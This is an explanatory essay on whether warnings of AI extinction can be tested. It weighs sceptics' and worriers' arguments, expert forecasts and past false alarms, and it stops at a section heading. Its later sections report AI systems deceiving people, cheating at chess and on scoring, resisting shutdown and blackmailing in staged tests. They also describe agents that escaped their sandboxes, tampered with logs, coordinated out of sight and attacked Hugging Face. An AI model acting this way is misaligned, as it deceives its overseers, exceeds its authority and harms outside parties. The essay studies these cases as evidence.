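When there is no direct record, people usually get their prior from a reference class, a set of past cases they think resemble the new one. The trouble with AI is that people choose very different classes.

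The least flattering comparison for claims of AI extinction risk is with prophecies of the end of the world, all of which have failed. After *n* failures and no successes, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next attempt a chance of 1 in (*n* + 2), so 200 failed prophecies would imply about 0.5% for the next one. The rule assumes that every prophecy is the same sort of thing, which is doubtful here because most prophets relied on scripture or visions and gave no mechanism that anyone could examine. The record is also biased, since nobody would be alive to write down a correct prediction of extinction, but that doesn't excuse failed predictions of smaller disasters.

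Other sceptics compare AI with earlier technologies. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, had set off a moral panic, and he cited the Pessimists Archive, which documents these episodes. In notes in the margins of the essay, the critic Alan Jacobs asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted bad outcomes from a technology and, if so, where those people were in the archive. His question is fair, because a collection of false alarms can't show how often alarms are false. A better comparison would be with technologies that could conceivably kill everybody. These include nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and few others, none of them even a century old. Humanity has survived them so far, but that record is too short to justify much confidence.

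People who worry about AI prefer to compare it with a more capable species. Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide, and people drove many other large animals to extinction without hating them. But gorillas didn't design us, which weakens the comparison. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern AI and a prominent sceptic, says that evolution gave social species a drive to dominate and that engineers have no reason to build it into a machine. Many less capable animals, such as rats and crows, also do well around people, so this comparison doesn't give a clear rate of extinction either.

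Another candidate comes from Alex Flint's 2021 essay *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, which compares AI with rapid shifts in power. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises its premises: highly capable AI is likely this century, rapid shifts in power have historically been dangerous, companies are deploying AI for profit and without coordination, and prudence calls for precaution. The argument doesn't require a theory of AI systems' goals. It supports a broad expectation of danger better than it supports extinction, because conquered peoples have usually suffered terribly but humanity has survived.

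These comparisons can support a prior of well under 1% or well over 10%, depending on which features of AI a person thinks matter. That is a disagreement about how AI works, and there is some evidence that people do disagree about this. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about AI into premises, and then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, 40% of the underlying disagreements were about causes, 26% were about forecasts and only 19% were about facts, although facts made up nearly 39% of the premises. In one pairing, LeCun says that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy answers that this history doesn't apply to a mistake that leaves no second chance.

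The figures describe podcast guests and depend on language models having sorted the disagreements correctly. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but that tested whether the models had represented each speaker accurately, which is an easier task than identifying where two speakers disagree.

### Andreessen and the missing premise

Andreessen's essay gives two reasons for dismissing the risk of extinction from AI. He calls the idea a "category error" because, he argues, AI is code that people own and control, did not evolve to fight for survival, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He also calls the worriers' position unscientific, and asks what its testable hypothesis is and what would falsify it. He then turns to motives, and compares people who worry about AI with apocalypse cults. Jacobs, who saw no plausible scenario in which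 AI would kill us all, pointed out that shouting "you're in a cult" does not answer the question of whether it will.

The section of the essay on extinction doesn't mention extraordinary claims. Andreessen brought up the principle in an interview for the Lex Fridman Podcast, and Koçak and colleagues reconstructed his argument there roughly as follows:

1. Arguments for existential risk from AI offer no testable hypothesis or predictive model, and nothing could falsify them.
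2. Claims of that kind are religious speculation and not science.
3. Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof.
4. The claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary. (He left this unstated.)
5. The arguments contradict themselves, because they imagine an AI that is clever enough to destroy the world and yet so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule derails it.
6. A self-contradictory argument cannot be sound. (He left this unstated too.)

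He concluded that the fear is unfounded speculation. The fourth premise most needs a defence, and he didn't give it one in that argument. This was unusual, since speakers in the study spelled out about 91% of their factual premises.

His essay does offer a possible defence, that a machine cannot have goals because it isn't alive. But a chess program isn't alive either, and it still finds the moves that beat its opponent. The risk depends on whether a system reliably picks actions that lead to some outcome, and companies now sell AI agents because the agents do this. The supposed contradiction has a similar answer. Being good at reaching goals doesn't guarantee having the goals that somebody else wanted, just as a brilliant lawyer may be working for the other side.

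Andreessen's firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to TIME, but that doesn't make his premises false.

### Thorstad on the singularity

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) observed that most popular scepticism about AI risk appears in newspapers and opinion pieces, and that academics have paid it much less attention. The philosopher David Thorstad is one of the exceptions, and he uses the principle more carefully than Andreessen does. Thorstad (2024) argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis, which holds that self-improving AI systems will quickly become far more intelligent than people, depends on assumptions about growth that nobody has adequately supported.

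The hypothesis is that the general intelligence of machines will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* adds that this would take years or months at the most. Thorstad thinks this is an extraordinary prediction, because accelerating processes usually slow down before long. He uses the principle better than Andreessen does, since he identifies the ordinary pattern that the predicted growth would have to break.

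He also gives specific reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. One slow step can hold up a whole process, however fast the other steps become. Computing runs into physical limits, and enormous increases in computing power have often produced only modest improvements in what programs can do. Computer chips are a well-known example of the first problem. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

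A defender of the hypothesis can reply that AI would change the supply of researchers. If software can do the research, a company can have 18 times as many researchers by buying more computers, and their work can produce better software that does still more research. Whether this more than offsets the growing difficulty of the problems depends on quantities that people are only beginning to measure. Thorstad's argument justifies a low prior for an explosion lasting months, but it can't rule one out.

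It also leaves much of the case for AI risk unanswered. The basic argument requires that machines outperform people and have the wrong goals, but not that this happens quickly. Thorstad did not claim to have refuted every version of the argument. Slower progress would give people more time to notice and fix problems, which would make catastrophe less likely unless they spent that time handing more and more decisions to the machines.

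### Is safety the extraordinary claim?

Robin Hanson, the economist who had debated Yudkowsky, questioned the principle in *Extraordinary Claims Are Extraordinary Evidence* (2007). He argued that people rarely make wildly improbable claims for no reason, so when someone does make one, that is evidence for it, and sometimes strong evidence.

How much evidence an improbable claim needs depends on how often people would make it if it were false. Laplace illustrated this with an urn. Suppose it holds a million balls, one black and the rest white, and a witness who is right 99 times out of 100 says that the black ball came out. He would say the same thing whenever he misreported a white ball, so the chance that he is right is only about 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that the balls are numbered, and he says that number 417,203 came out. This was just as improbable beforehand, but a mistaken witness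 could have named any of the other numbers and would rarely have named this one, so his report is about 99% likely to be true.

People have often wrongly predicted the end of the world, so such a prediction is weak evidence on its own. It is somewhat stronger when it comes from people who understand the technology and have built their careers on it, as Hinton did. Even then, it is better evidence that they are sincere than that they are right. A large number of reports can also mislead. *Epistemics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the principle, opens with a writer who looked into the more than 100,000 UFO sightings since 1940. About 5% are hard to explain, and the writer felt forced to give substantial weight to the idea that secret groups, on Earth or beyond it, have amazing devices. But with that many sightings, one would expect thousands of puzzling ones even if no such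 devices existed.

According to Koçak and colleagues, Yampolskiy places the burden of proof on the companies that expect to build a superintelligence and stay in control of it, because he considers theirs the extraordinary claim. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more, even as it modified itself, and that nobody has ever maintained a complex program that well.

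This argument is partly sound. If a machine far more capable than people ever exists, people will either stay safe from it or not, and the two probabilities must add up to 100%. The two outcomes can't both be extraordinary, and anyone who treats safety as the default needs a reason. But Yampolskiy's own standard is as demanding as Deming's. No aircraft or power station comes with a guarantee of zero faults for a century, and people use them because engineers can keep the faults from being fatal. LeCun likewise compares AI to turbojets, which became safe over decades of refinement, but the comparison holds only if people can survive AI's early failures.

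*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a more practical way to share the burden of proof, through a code of duties for researchers who say that a system is safe. These duties include transparency, adversarial testing, and audits of the researchers' own uncertainty. Drug regulators already take a similar approach, requiring manufacturers to show that a new drug is acceptably safe instead of leaving the public to prove that it isn't.

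Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest award with Hinton and LeCun for work on modern AI, takes a similar line in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). He goes through objections ranging from the view that human-level AI is impossible to the view that companies will surely build only well-behaved systems, and asks how anyone could be confident enough in each to rely on it. He argues that nobody currently knows how to make a superhuman AI behave as its developers intend, and that this ignorance is a reason for caution when the possible loss is so large, though he doesn't claim to know that catastrophe is coming. A sceptic can accept all of that and still think the risk very small, but Bengio does establish that the lack of proof of danger is not an argument for going ahead.

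### Acting on a 1% risk

Much of the disagreement about proof comes from confusing what to believe with what to do. Homeowners buy fire insurance even though they are nearly certain that their house won't burn down this year. Courts, on the other hand, acquit defendants who are probably guilty, because they consider a wrongful conviction worse than a wrongful acquittal.

Suppose that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Most people who put the risk that low would say they don't believe AI will cause extinction. But with about 8 billion people alive, a 1% risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting anyone born later. Now suppose that a precaution costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk from 1% to 0.9%. It prevents 8 million deaths in expectation, at $125,000 each. American government agencies routinely value a life at more than $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule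 is worth its cost, so by their standard this precaution is easily worth $1 trillion.

The weakest number in this calculation is usually the assumption that the precaution would cut the risk by a tenth. If it cut the risk by only a thousandth, it would prevent 80,000 expected deaths at a cost of $12.5 million each, which is roughly break-even for an American agency and far too expensive by the standards of most of the world. Campaigners therefore need to show that their proposal would reduce the risk, as well as that the risk is 1%.

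Delaying advanced AI can also lead to deaths. Around 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, postponing it for a year would mean 600,000 more deaths, and a pause that prevents 8 million expected deaths would still be well worth it. If it would prevent 20%, the delay would mean 12 million more deaths and the pause would do more harm than good. Andreessen, who expects AI to help cure all diseases, would presumably choose a figure closer to 20%. A very low estimate of the risk would strengthen his case, but he doesn't strictly need one.

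### Pascal's mugging

An obvious objection to this kind of arithmetic is that a big enough loss seems to justify anything. Yudkowsky named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use powers from outside our universe to kill an unimaginable number of people. The victim puts the chance of this at one in a trillion trillion. The stranger then raises the number of people until even that chance amounts to a million expected deaths, so the calculation favours paying this stranger and any other who makes the same threat.

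Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong. Hanson suggested that the prior should shrink as the threat grows, because very few people can ever decide the fate of so many others. Others refuse to act on probabilities below some threshold, or distrust any calculation that depends on a number too small to estimate. When a probability is that tiny, the opposite effect is often about as likely; for example, the stranger might kill the same number of people because the victim *did* pay.

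Enormous stakes alone don't make the objection apply. People insure against risks far smaller than 1%, and engineers redesign aircraft because of them. Bengio made this point to readers who compared the worry about AI with Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God on the slim chance of an infinite reward. He answered that the arguments about AI risk and researchers' opinions don't suggest infinitesimal probabilities.

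The objection that an argument is a Pascal's mugging applies when someone admits that the chance is negligible and relies on the size of the future to make up for it. Karnofsky rejected an appeal of this kind in his 2012 review. The objection doesn't apply just because someone makes a small contribution to a large effort. One donor among a million may change the risk by a minute amount, but so does one voter or one taxpayer who helps pay for a flood barrier.

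A harder case in between is a campaigner who has learned that one in a trillion sounds silly and says 1% instead, with no more basis for it. The calculation then looks respectable. Kruel was in effect asking about this when he wanted to know where the institute's probabilities came from. A defence against the charge of Pascal's mugging is therefore only as good as the evidence that the risk is around 1%, which brings back the question of the prior.

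### Fears about the Large Hadron Collider

The same arithmetic could have justified stopping the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that the European physics laboratory CERN switched on in 2008. Some people feared that its collisions would create microscopic black holes, or a strange form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Two of them sued in an American court to prevent it from starting. If there had been a 1% chance that they were right, no discovery in physics would have been worth the risk.

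CERN's safety reviewers had specific evidence that the collider was safe. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth with at least as much energy for billions of years, and the reviewers calculated that these collisions were equivalent to about 100,000 of the collider's entire research programmes. Critics pointed out that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth, while one made by the collider might be slow enough to stay. The physicists replied that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes, and that these stars still exist. The claim that the collider was dangerous was extraordinary even by Deming's strict test, because a vast number of observations contradicted it almost directly.

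*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) used the collider to show that an argument which puts a risk at one in a billion does not make the real risk that low. The argument might contain a mistake, and scientists make mistakes far more often than once in a billion papers. The estimate then depends mostly on how likely a mistake is and how dangerous the experiment would be if there were one. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg thought that people assessing such risks should check an argument in several independent ways, as evidence from cosmic rays and dense stars helped physicists to do, but they did not conclude that the collider was dangerous.

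AI has no equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence for the collider's safety. No superhuman machine has ever existed on this planet or, as far as anyone knows, on another, and no theory of intelligence is nearly as well tested as particle physics. So sceptics can't dismiss extinction from AI with the confidence that physicists had about the collider, and the people giving the warnings can't calculate the danger as an astronomer calculates the path of an asteroid. CERN did publish its reasons before it switched the collider on, which gave outside physicists the chance to check them for errors.

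## Can claims of AI catastrophe be tested, and how have past warnings fared?

Warnings of extinction from AI could be tested even though people can't observe the extinction in advance. Astronomers, for example, can test the physics behind the fear of an asteroid wiping out humanity by studying smaller impacts. The case for AI risk likewise needs a theory that also predicts events people would live to see.

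### The charge of unfalsifiability

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would have goals very different from human ones and would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Its main analogy is with evolution, which selected our ancestors for having descendants but produced humans who love ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give machines equally unforeseeable preferences. They also think developers will get only one try, because they can test their methods only on machines too weak to kill everyone, and the methods must then work on the first machine that could.

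Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, replied that the book has almost no evidence for any of this. They argued that a theory about what training does to a machine's goals should also predict something about existing machines, and that it is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it only makes predictions about future superintelligence. They agreed that asking to see a hostile superintelligence would be unreasonable.

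Barnett and his co-authors found that the book's chapter on why AI would have alien goals contained an 800-word conversation between two extraterrestrials, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, and practically no research. The book's online appendix does list real cases, such as Anthropic's Claude cheating on coding tasks and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and his co-authors considered these to be human vices, so they thought the cases fitted the theory that AI picks up human drives better than the theory that it has alien ones.

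Barnett and colleagues' best objection is to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a friendly chatbot is poor evidence of friendly goals, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues compared this to suspecting a co-worker who brings in home-made cookies of planning to poison the office. The comparison is a little unfair, since people have long experience of co-workers, who haven't been trained in this way. But if friendly and hostile machines would both behave well for now, good behaviour can't help anyone tell them apart, and Yudkowsky and Soares need some other observation that could.

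The essay is inconsistent about whether the book's theory can be tested. It points out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone, although it says the theory would most naturally predict such plotting. If so, the theory is falsifiable and has done badly, and a critic can't also say that it makes no predictions about current systems. The fairer complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares never said beforehand what weak systems would do, so readers can't tell whether the theory passed.

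The essay's alternative is also hard to test. Language models learn from human writing, so almost anything they do will have some human precedent. Barnett and his co-authors also set aside the strange behaviour that deliberately hostile inputs produce in models, because they see no reason to think a superintelligence would face such inputs. They don't say what a model would have to do to count as alien.

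They make two further arguments that don't depend on falsifiability. First, evolution can only change genes, which contain nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts the whole network directly, much as experience adjusts a brain. A person who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will reliably condemn it too, and they expect AI to be about as predictable. Second, they reject the idea that people will have only one chance to make AI safe. Microsoft is far too powerful to switch off like a tool but far too weak to conquer the world, and AI systems will presumably pass through a similar stage, when people can still find and fix faults. They say language models became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 through this kind of correction.

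That last point is evidence for their side. But it supports optimism about later systems only if each generation's faults are visible, and the book mainly warns of a machine that behaves well because it is too weak to do otherwise.

### Replies on the forum

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work. After someone reposted their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader called the arguments reasonable but found it hard to read them in good faith, given that business. Barnett answered that he had publicly disputed claims about AI risk since at least 2023, well before he thought of starting a company, and that a person who only wanted money could have kept quiet. He admitted that he stood to profit from his views far more than Yudkowsky did. Others pointed out that MIRI's staff also depend on their opinions for a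 living, and much of the thread became a quarrel about salaries, but neither side's financial interests affect whether the book's theory is testable.

Some readers did discuss the argument. One thought it silly to demand experiments when a danger follows logically from what a future system would be able to do. Logic can show that a capable system *might* deceive its trainers, but showing that it probably will requires premises about what training does, and those have to be checked against evidence. The same reader had a better reply about evolution, which was that developers choose a fairly simple rule for adjusting the network's internal numbers rather than the numbers themselves, and genes do roughly the same for a brain.

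Another reader thought the dispute over "alien" goals was a distraction, since a superintelligent human with selfish goals would be dangerous enough. Someone objected that this was no longer Yudkowsky's argument. That is true, so refuting the book would still leave a simpler case for concern, which only requires the machine's goals to be wrong.

### What people could observe in advance

The basic argument for AI existential risk implies some things that people can look for now. The table lists four, each with the kind of result that should make a believer less confident.

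| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI systems exploit gaps between the goal that developers wrote down and the one they meant. | More capable systems do this less, even on tasks where nobody has patched the gap. |
| Agents acquire access or resources that nobody gave them when this helps with a task. | Agents on long tasks with weak safeguards stay within their limits. |
| Systems behave better when they can tell that somebody is testing them. | They behave equally well in tests and in ordinary use that somebody later checks. |
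| Developers cannot reliably train these habits away. | A fix keeps working on much more capable systems. |

Little of the argument would remain if all four failed. But extinction wouldn't follow even if all four held, because the machines would also need enough power to defeat everyone who tried to stop them.

Bets are another way to make people commit to their predictions, but someone who expects everyone to die has no use for winnings paid afterwards. Two readers of the essay tried to solve this by having the sceptic pay first and the worrier repay a larger sum in 2035. The sceptic expected his investments to grow by about 7.5% a year after inflation, or 1.92 times over nine years. He also saw a one-in-four chance that the other person wouldn't repay him, so he needed 1.92 ÷ 0.75, or about 2.56 times his money back. Because he put the chance of human extinction this century at much less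 than 1%, these terms depended more on whether a stranger would repay him than on the risk from AI.

### The evidence in 2023

Hadshar (2023) wrote *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. She reviewed the literature, collected published examples and interviewed six researchers who worked on the problem, but no sceptics. She concluded that the evidence was "concerning but inconclusive", and that nobody could be very confident either that the risk was large or that it didn't exist.

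Hadshar found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which a system does what its instructions literally reward rather than what its designers wanted. For example, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to drive the boat in circles, crashing and catching fire, because that scored more points than finishing the race. In a more serious case, an American healthcare system used medical costs to estimate how ill patients were. Hospitals spent less on Black patients, so the program rated them as healthier than equally sick white patients. Nothing she found was catastrophic, but one study suggested that more capable systems stray further from the intended goal, sometimes suddenly.

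The evidence was weaker for goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it later. One program learned to find cheese in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the program still went to the corner. The demonstration is crude, and nobody could look inside the program to see whether it had any goal.

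The theoretical case for power-seeking was much stronger than the empirical evidence. Mathematicians had proved that, under certain assumptions, most goals make it worthwhile for an agent to keep its options open. But Hadshar knew of no real AI system that had sought power in the relevant sense. Some language models had produced text expressing a wish to avoid being shut down, but this may only reflect the many stories about robots in their training data.

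Her interviews also bear on falsifiability. One researcher guessed that conceptual arguments made up about 60% of the case and examples 40%. Another agreed that current systems' abilities weren't very important to their view. Sceptics are right that people who hold a belief mainly for theoretical reasons won't change it much when an experiment finds nothing.

### Lessons from talking apes

Over the next two years researchers reported many experiments in which language models lied, cheated or resisted shutdown. The most careful criticism of this work came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI for dangerous abilities. Its paper *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compared claims that models "scheme", or covertly and strategically pursue the wrong goals, to research from the 1960s and 1970s that seemed to show apes learning human language.

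The ape researchers were sincere and very excited. When a chimpanzee named Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and her trainers took this for an original phrase. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted every sign his own chimpanzee, Nim, made. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs long and repeatedly demanded an orange. The videos showed that trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it, and funding for the field collapsed.

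Summerfield and colleagues thought that research on scheming relied too much on anecdotes. One famous anecdote is that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. When people repeat this story, they usually leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

The critics also found that many experiments lacked a proper comparison. In one, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. The researchers warned governments that models might hide their abilities, but the result could mean only that models follow instructions. In another, models played chess against a much stronger program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74% of games, and the critics accepted that as cheating. But the researchers' definition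 of a hack also included unexpected moves, which might only have been bad ones.

Some results depended heavily on the scenario in which the model was tested. A model told both to finish a set of problems at all costs and to let itself be shut down will sometimes keep working. The institute's team pointed out that a model might waver in the same way if it were told to recommend one dessert and then told that another was better, and that nobody would call that a threat to humanity. In a well-known Anthropic test, a model blackmailed an employee over an extramarital affair, but the test's designers had closed off the other ways for it to reach its goal. Anthropic had said prominently that the scenario was artificial.

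The critics' last complaint was about language. One paper used forms of the word "pretending" 137 times, although it isn't clear what pretence means for a system that can play any character. Another said that models "know" when somebody is evaluating them, because the models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. The critics replied that a program that can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors.

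They asked researchers to report how often a behaviour occurs whenever they describe a striking example, to include control conditions, to say clearly what would count as scheming, and to avoid words for mental states that the results don't justify. They praised the field for publishing its data and code, though as far as they could see none of the main studies had yet passed formal peer review. They said they wanted better methods because the danger deserved to be taken seriously.

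How much these standards matter depends on the claim. Showing that models are *likely* to blackmail people requires a control group and a realistic setting, but one good example is enough to refute a company's statement that its model never does so. The complaint about language is the weakest, because customers deal with the character a model plays, and if that character deceives them, it hardly matters to them whether there is anything behind it.

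### The Hugging Face incident

In a June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) gave little weight to staged demonstrations of this sort. It found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their authority, sometimes outrageously, to finish a task or appear to have finished it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done anything comparable to gain long-term power.

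A much larger case followed within weeks, when OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents, each in its own supposedly sealed computing environment, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked throughout the test, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheat, and tried to tamper with the logs.

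The agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. METR reported in August that the board held more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The investigators thought that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. At least one agent described the activity in its reasoning as malicious and took no part.

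The incident avoids several of the problems the UK institute's researchers described. Nobody had written a story to tempt the agents into attacking Hugging Face, the victim was a real company, and investigators had records of what the agents wrote to each other. However, there was no control group, and the 700 agents shared a message board, so they can't be counted as independent cases.

The incident is strong evidence for the first prediction in the table and good evidence for the second, because the agents took access that nobody had given them. Like the boat that drove in circles, they gamed their specification, but with far more skill and a real victim. The incident also showed that a leading company could take a week to discover what its own systems had done. But the agents were apparently pursuing a better score, and the investigators did not find that they were trying to gain lasting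 control over anyone. Nor did the incident show that agents could keep going once people were determined to stop them, or that they could kill anybody.

Barnett and his co-authors had already named cheating for reward as one of the more plausible risks, because it had happened before. They can reasonably treat the incident as a fault for engineers to fix, while Yudkowsky and Soares can say they would expect it from machines whose goals nobody controls. We should learn more from whether the fix works. If similar agents keep breaking out after OpenAI has trained them not to, the case for gradual repair will look much weaker.

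### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

Critics also ask how earlier warnings turned out. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel collected some of Yudkowsky's worst forecasts after Yudkowsky began writing as if extinction were practically certain. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, argued that people shouldn't trust Yudkowsky's probabilities more than those of any other intelligent person who had studied the subject for a long time. But Garfinkel thought the risk deserved extremely serious attention.

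In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected powerful nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, "no later than 2010". He thought someone would almost certainly misuse it to destroy humanity unless a superintelligence arrived first. In 2001 his institute guessed that its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Neither the nanotechnology nor the institute's AI arrived by the predicted dates.

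Another example comes from the 2008 debate with Hanson, in which Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement, without much computing power, discovering a few deep insights and writing an AI that could then reprogram itself. He suggested that world economic output might plausibly grow by a factor of 10<sup>20</sup> in little more than a week. Hanson put more weight on hardware and accumulated knowledge, and AI has since advanced mainly through enormous amounts of computing and data.

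Garfinkel said he had cherry-picked these cases. Readers objected that the 2001 estimate came with a warning that it was "only a guess" and depended on funding. They also said Yudkowsky had long since disowned everything he wrote that early. Others thought anyone who makes bold claims about a new subject will get some of them badly wrong, and that more cautious people had no failures because they had predicted nothing.

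Garfinkel later accepted part of this criticism. He said he should either have defended his conclusion about trust more fully or dropped it, and should have explained how he chose the examples. He might also have left out the example about whether a rational machine must behave as if it were maximising a single quantity. But he still thought the record showed a tendency towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He didn't accept that the nanotechnology forecast was like a silly school essay, because Yudkowsky had helped to found an organisation based on it.

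That seems right, and it is a good reason to discount Yudkowsky's near-certainty. It is a much weaker reason to doubt his arguments, which other people can examine without trusting him. He also did better on at least one numerical forecast. In a public exchange recorded in 2022, he gave AI a more than 16% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the more moderate safety researcher Paul Christiano gave it 8%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

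His supporters sometimes also credit him with foreseeing that AI would game its instructions. A reader of Barnett and colleagues' work pointed out that researchers already knew about this problem. In a 1998 paper, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle got a reward whenever it moved towards its target and no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles.

### GPT-2 and biological weapons

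People often cite GPT-2 as the classic false alarm. In February 2019, OpenAI published only a small version of the model because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The fear was exaggerated for that model, which soon looked primitive. But OpenAI hadn't said that GPT-2 might end the world, and the precaution delayed the full release by only nine months.

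Warnings about biological weapons are more serious. In July 2023, Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might supply the missing knowledge that would let many more people carry out large biological attacks. Hong and colleagues tested part of this claim in a randomised trial in summer 2025, published in February 2026. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus. Some participants could use AI models and the internet, while the rest could use only the internet.

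In the group with AI, 5.2% of participants (about four people) completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five) in the group without it. This counts against the claim that chatbots had already turned beginners into virologists. But with so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers' combined estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and a large benefit. The participants were also beginners using models from mid-2025, so the result doesn't settle how much a trained biologist could do with a newer model.

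### Warnings without a date

Many of the warnings described as failures were not predictions. Neither the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter nor the Center for AI Safety's statement gave a date for a disaster. Hinton did give a range in 2023, saying he expected AI to surpass people in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call him wrong before 2043. Avoiding dates spares campaigners the embarrassment of a failed prediction but also prevents them from being proved right.

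Proposed rules can look like failed predictions too. A 2023 report by the Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, put models trained with as few as 10<sup>23</sup> calculations in a class that might threaten humanity if seriously misaligned. Meta had already publicly released a model trained with more than that, and it did no such harm. The report's threshold was a precaution, not a forecast, but setting it so low makes later limits harder to take seriously.

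Successful precautions can make the warnings behind them look mistaken. People remember the millennium bug as a false alarm because few computers failed on 1 January 2000, after programmers had spent years correcting the dates. If stricter safeguards prevent an AI disaster, the warnings that led to them will look like false alarms too.

### AI 2027 and the sceptics' forecasts

*AI 2027* makes predictions specific enough to test. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over safety concerns, and four co-authors published the scenario in April 2025. It describes AI progress almost month by month, and in one of its two endings AI exterminates humanity. It predicted that the best system would solve 85% of a standard set of programming problems by mid-2025, and the actual figure was about 75%. In February 2026, its authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had gone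 at roughly 65% of the predicted speed, while most of their descriptions of events were on track.

They graded their own predictions, but the predictions were public and anyone can repeat the grading. The results so far show that they were right about the direction of progress but overestimated its speed. The parts of the scenario that matter most for extinction come later, and accurate early predictions can't confirm them.

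Sceptics have more often erred by underestimating what AI would be able to do. In January 2022 LeCun said that no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn from text that an object on a table moves with the table when somebody pushes it. Models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. Professional forecasters have also underestimated progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how AI would score on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. The forecasters expected 12.7%, and the best system scored 50.3%.

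The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked a similar question in 2022. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. In 2026 the institute reported that recent test results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

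These mistakes weaken any reassurance that relies on AI staying weak for a long time. They don't show that capable AI will be hostile, and someone who misjudged how AI would do in mathematics contests can still be right about extinction. The institute found no clear link between its participants' short-term accuracy and their views on existential risk.

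## What do expert surveys and probability estimates show?

Both sides cite surveys of AI researchers, because nobody can observe an extinction in advance and few readers can judge the technical arguments. Campaigners cite a survey in which half the researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more. Sceptics cite another in which only about 3% said existential risk worried them most. Both figures are accurate, and they are compatible, because a researcher could put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about something else.

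### What experts know about extinction

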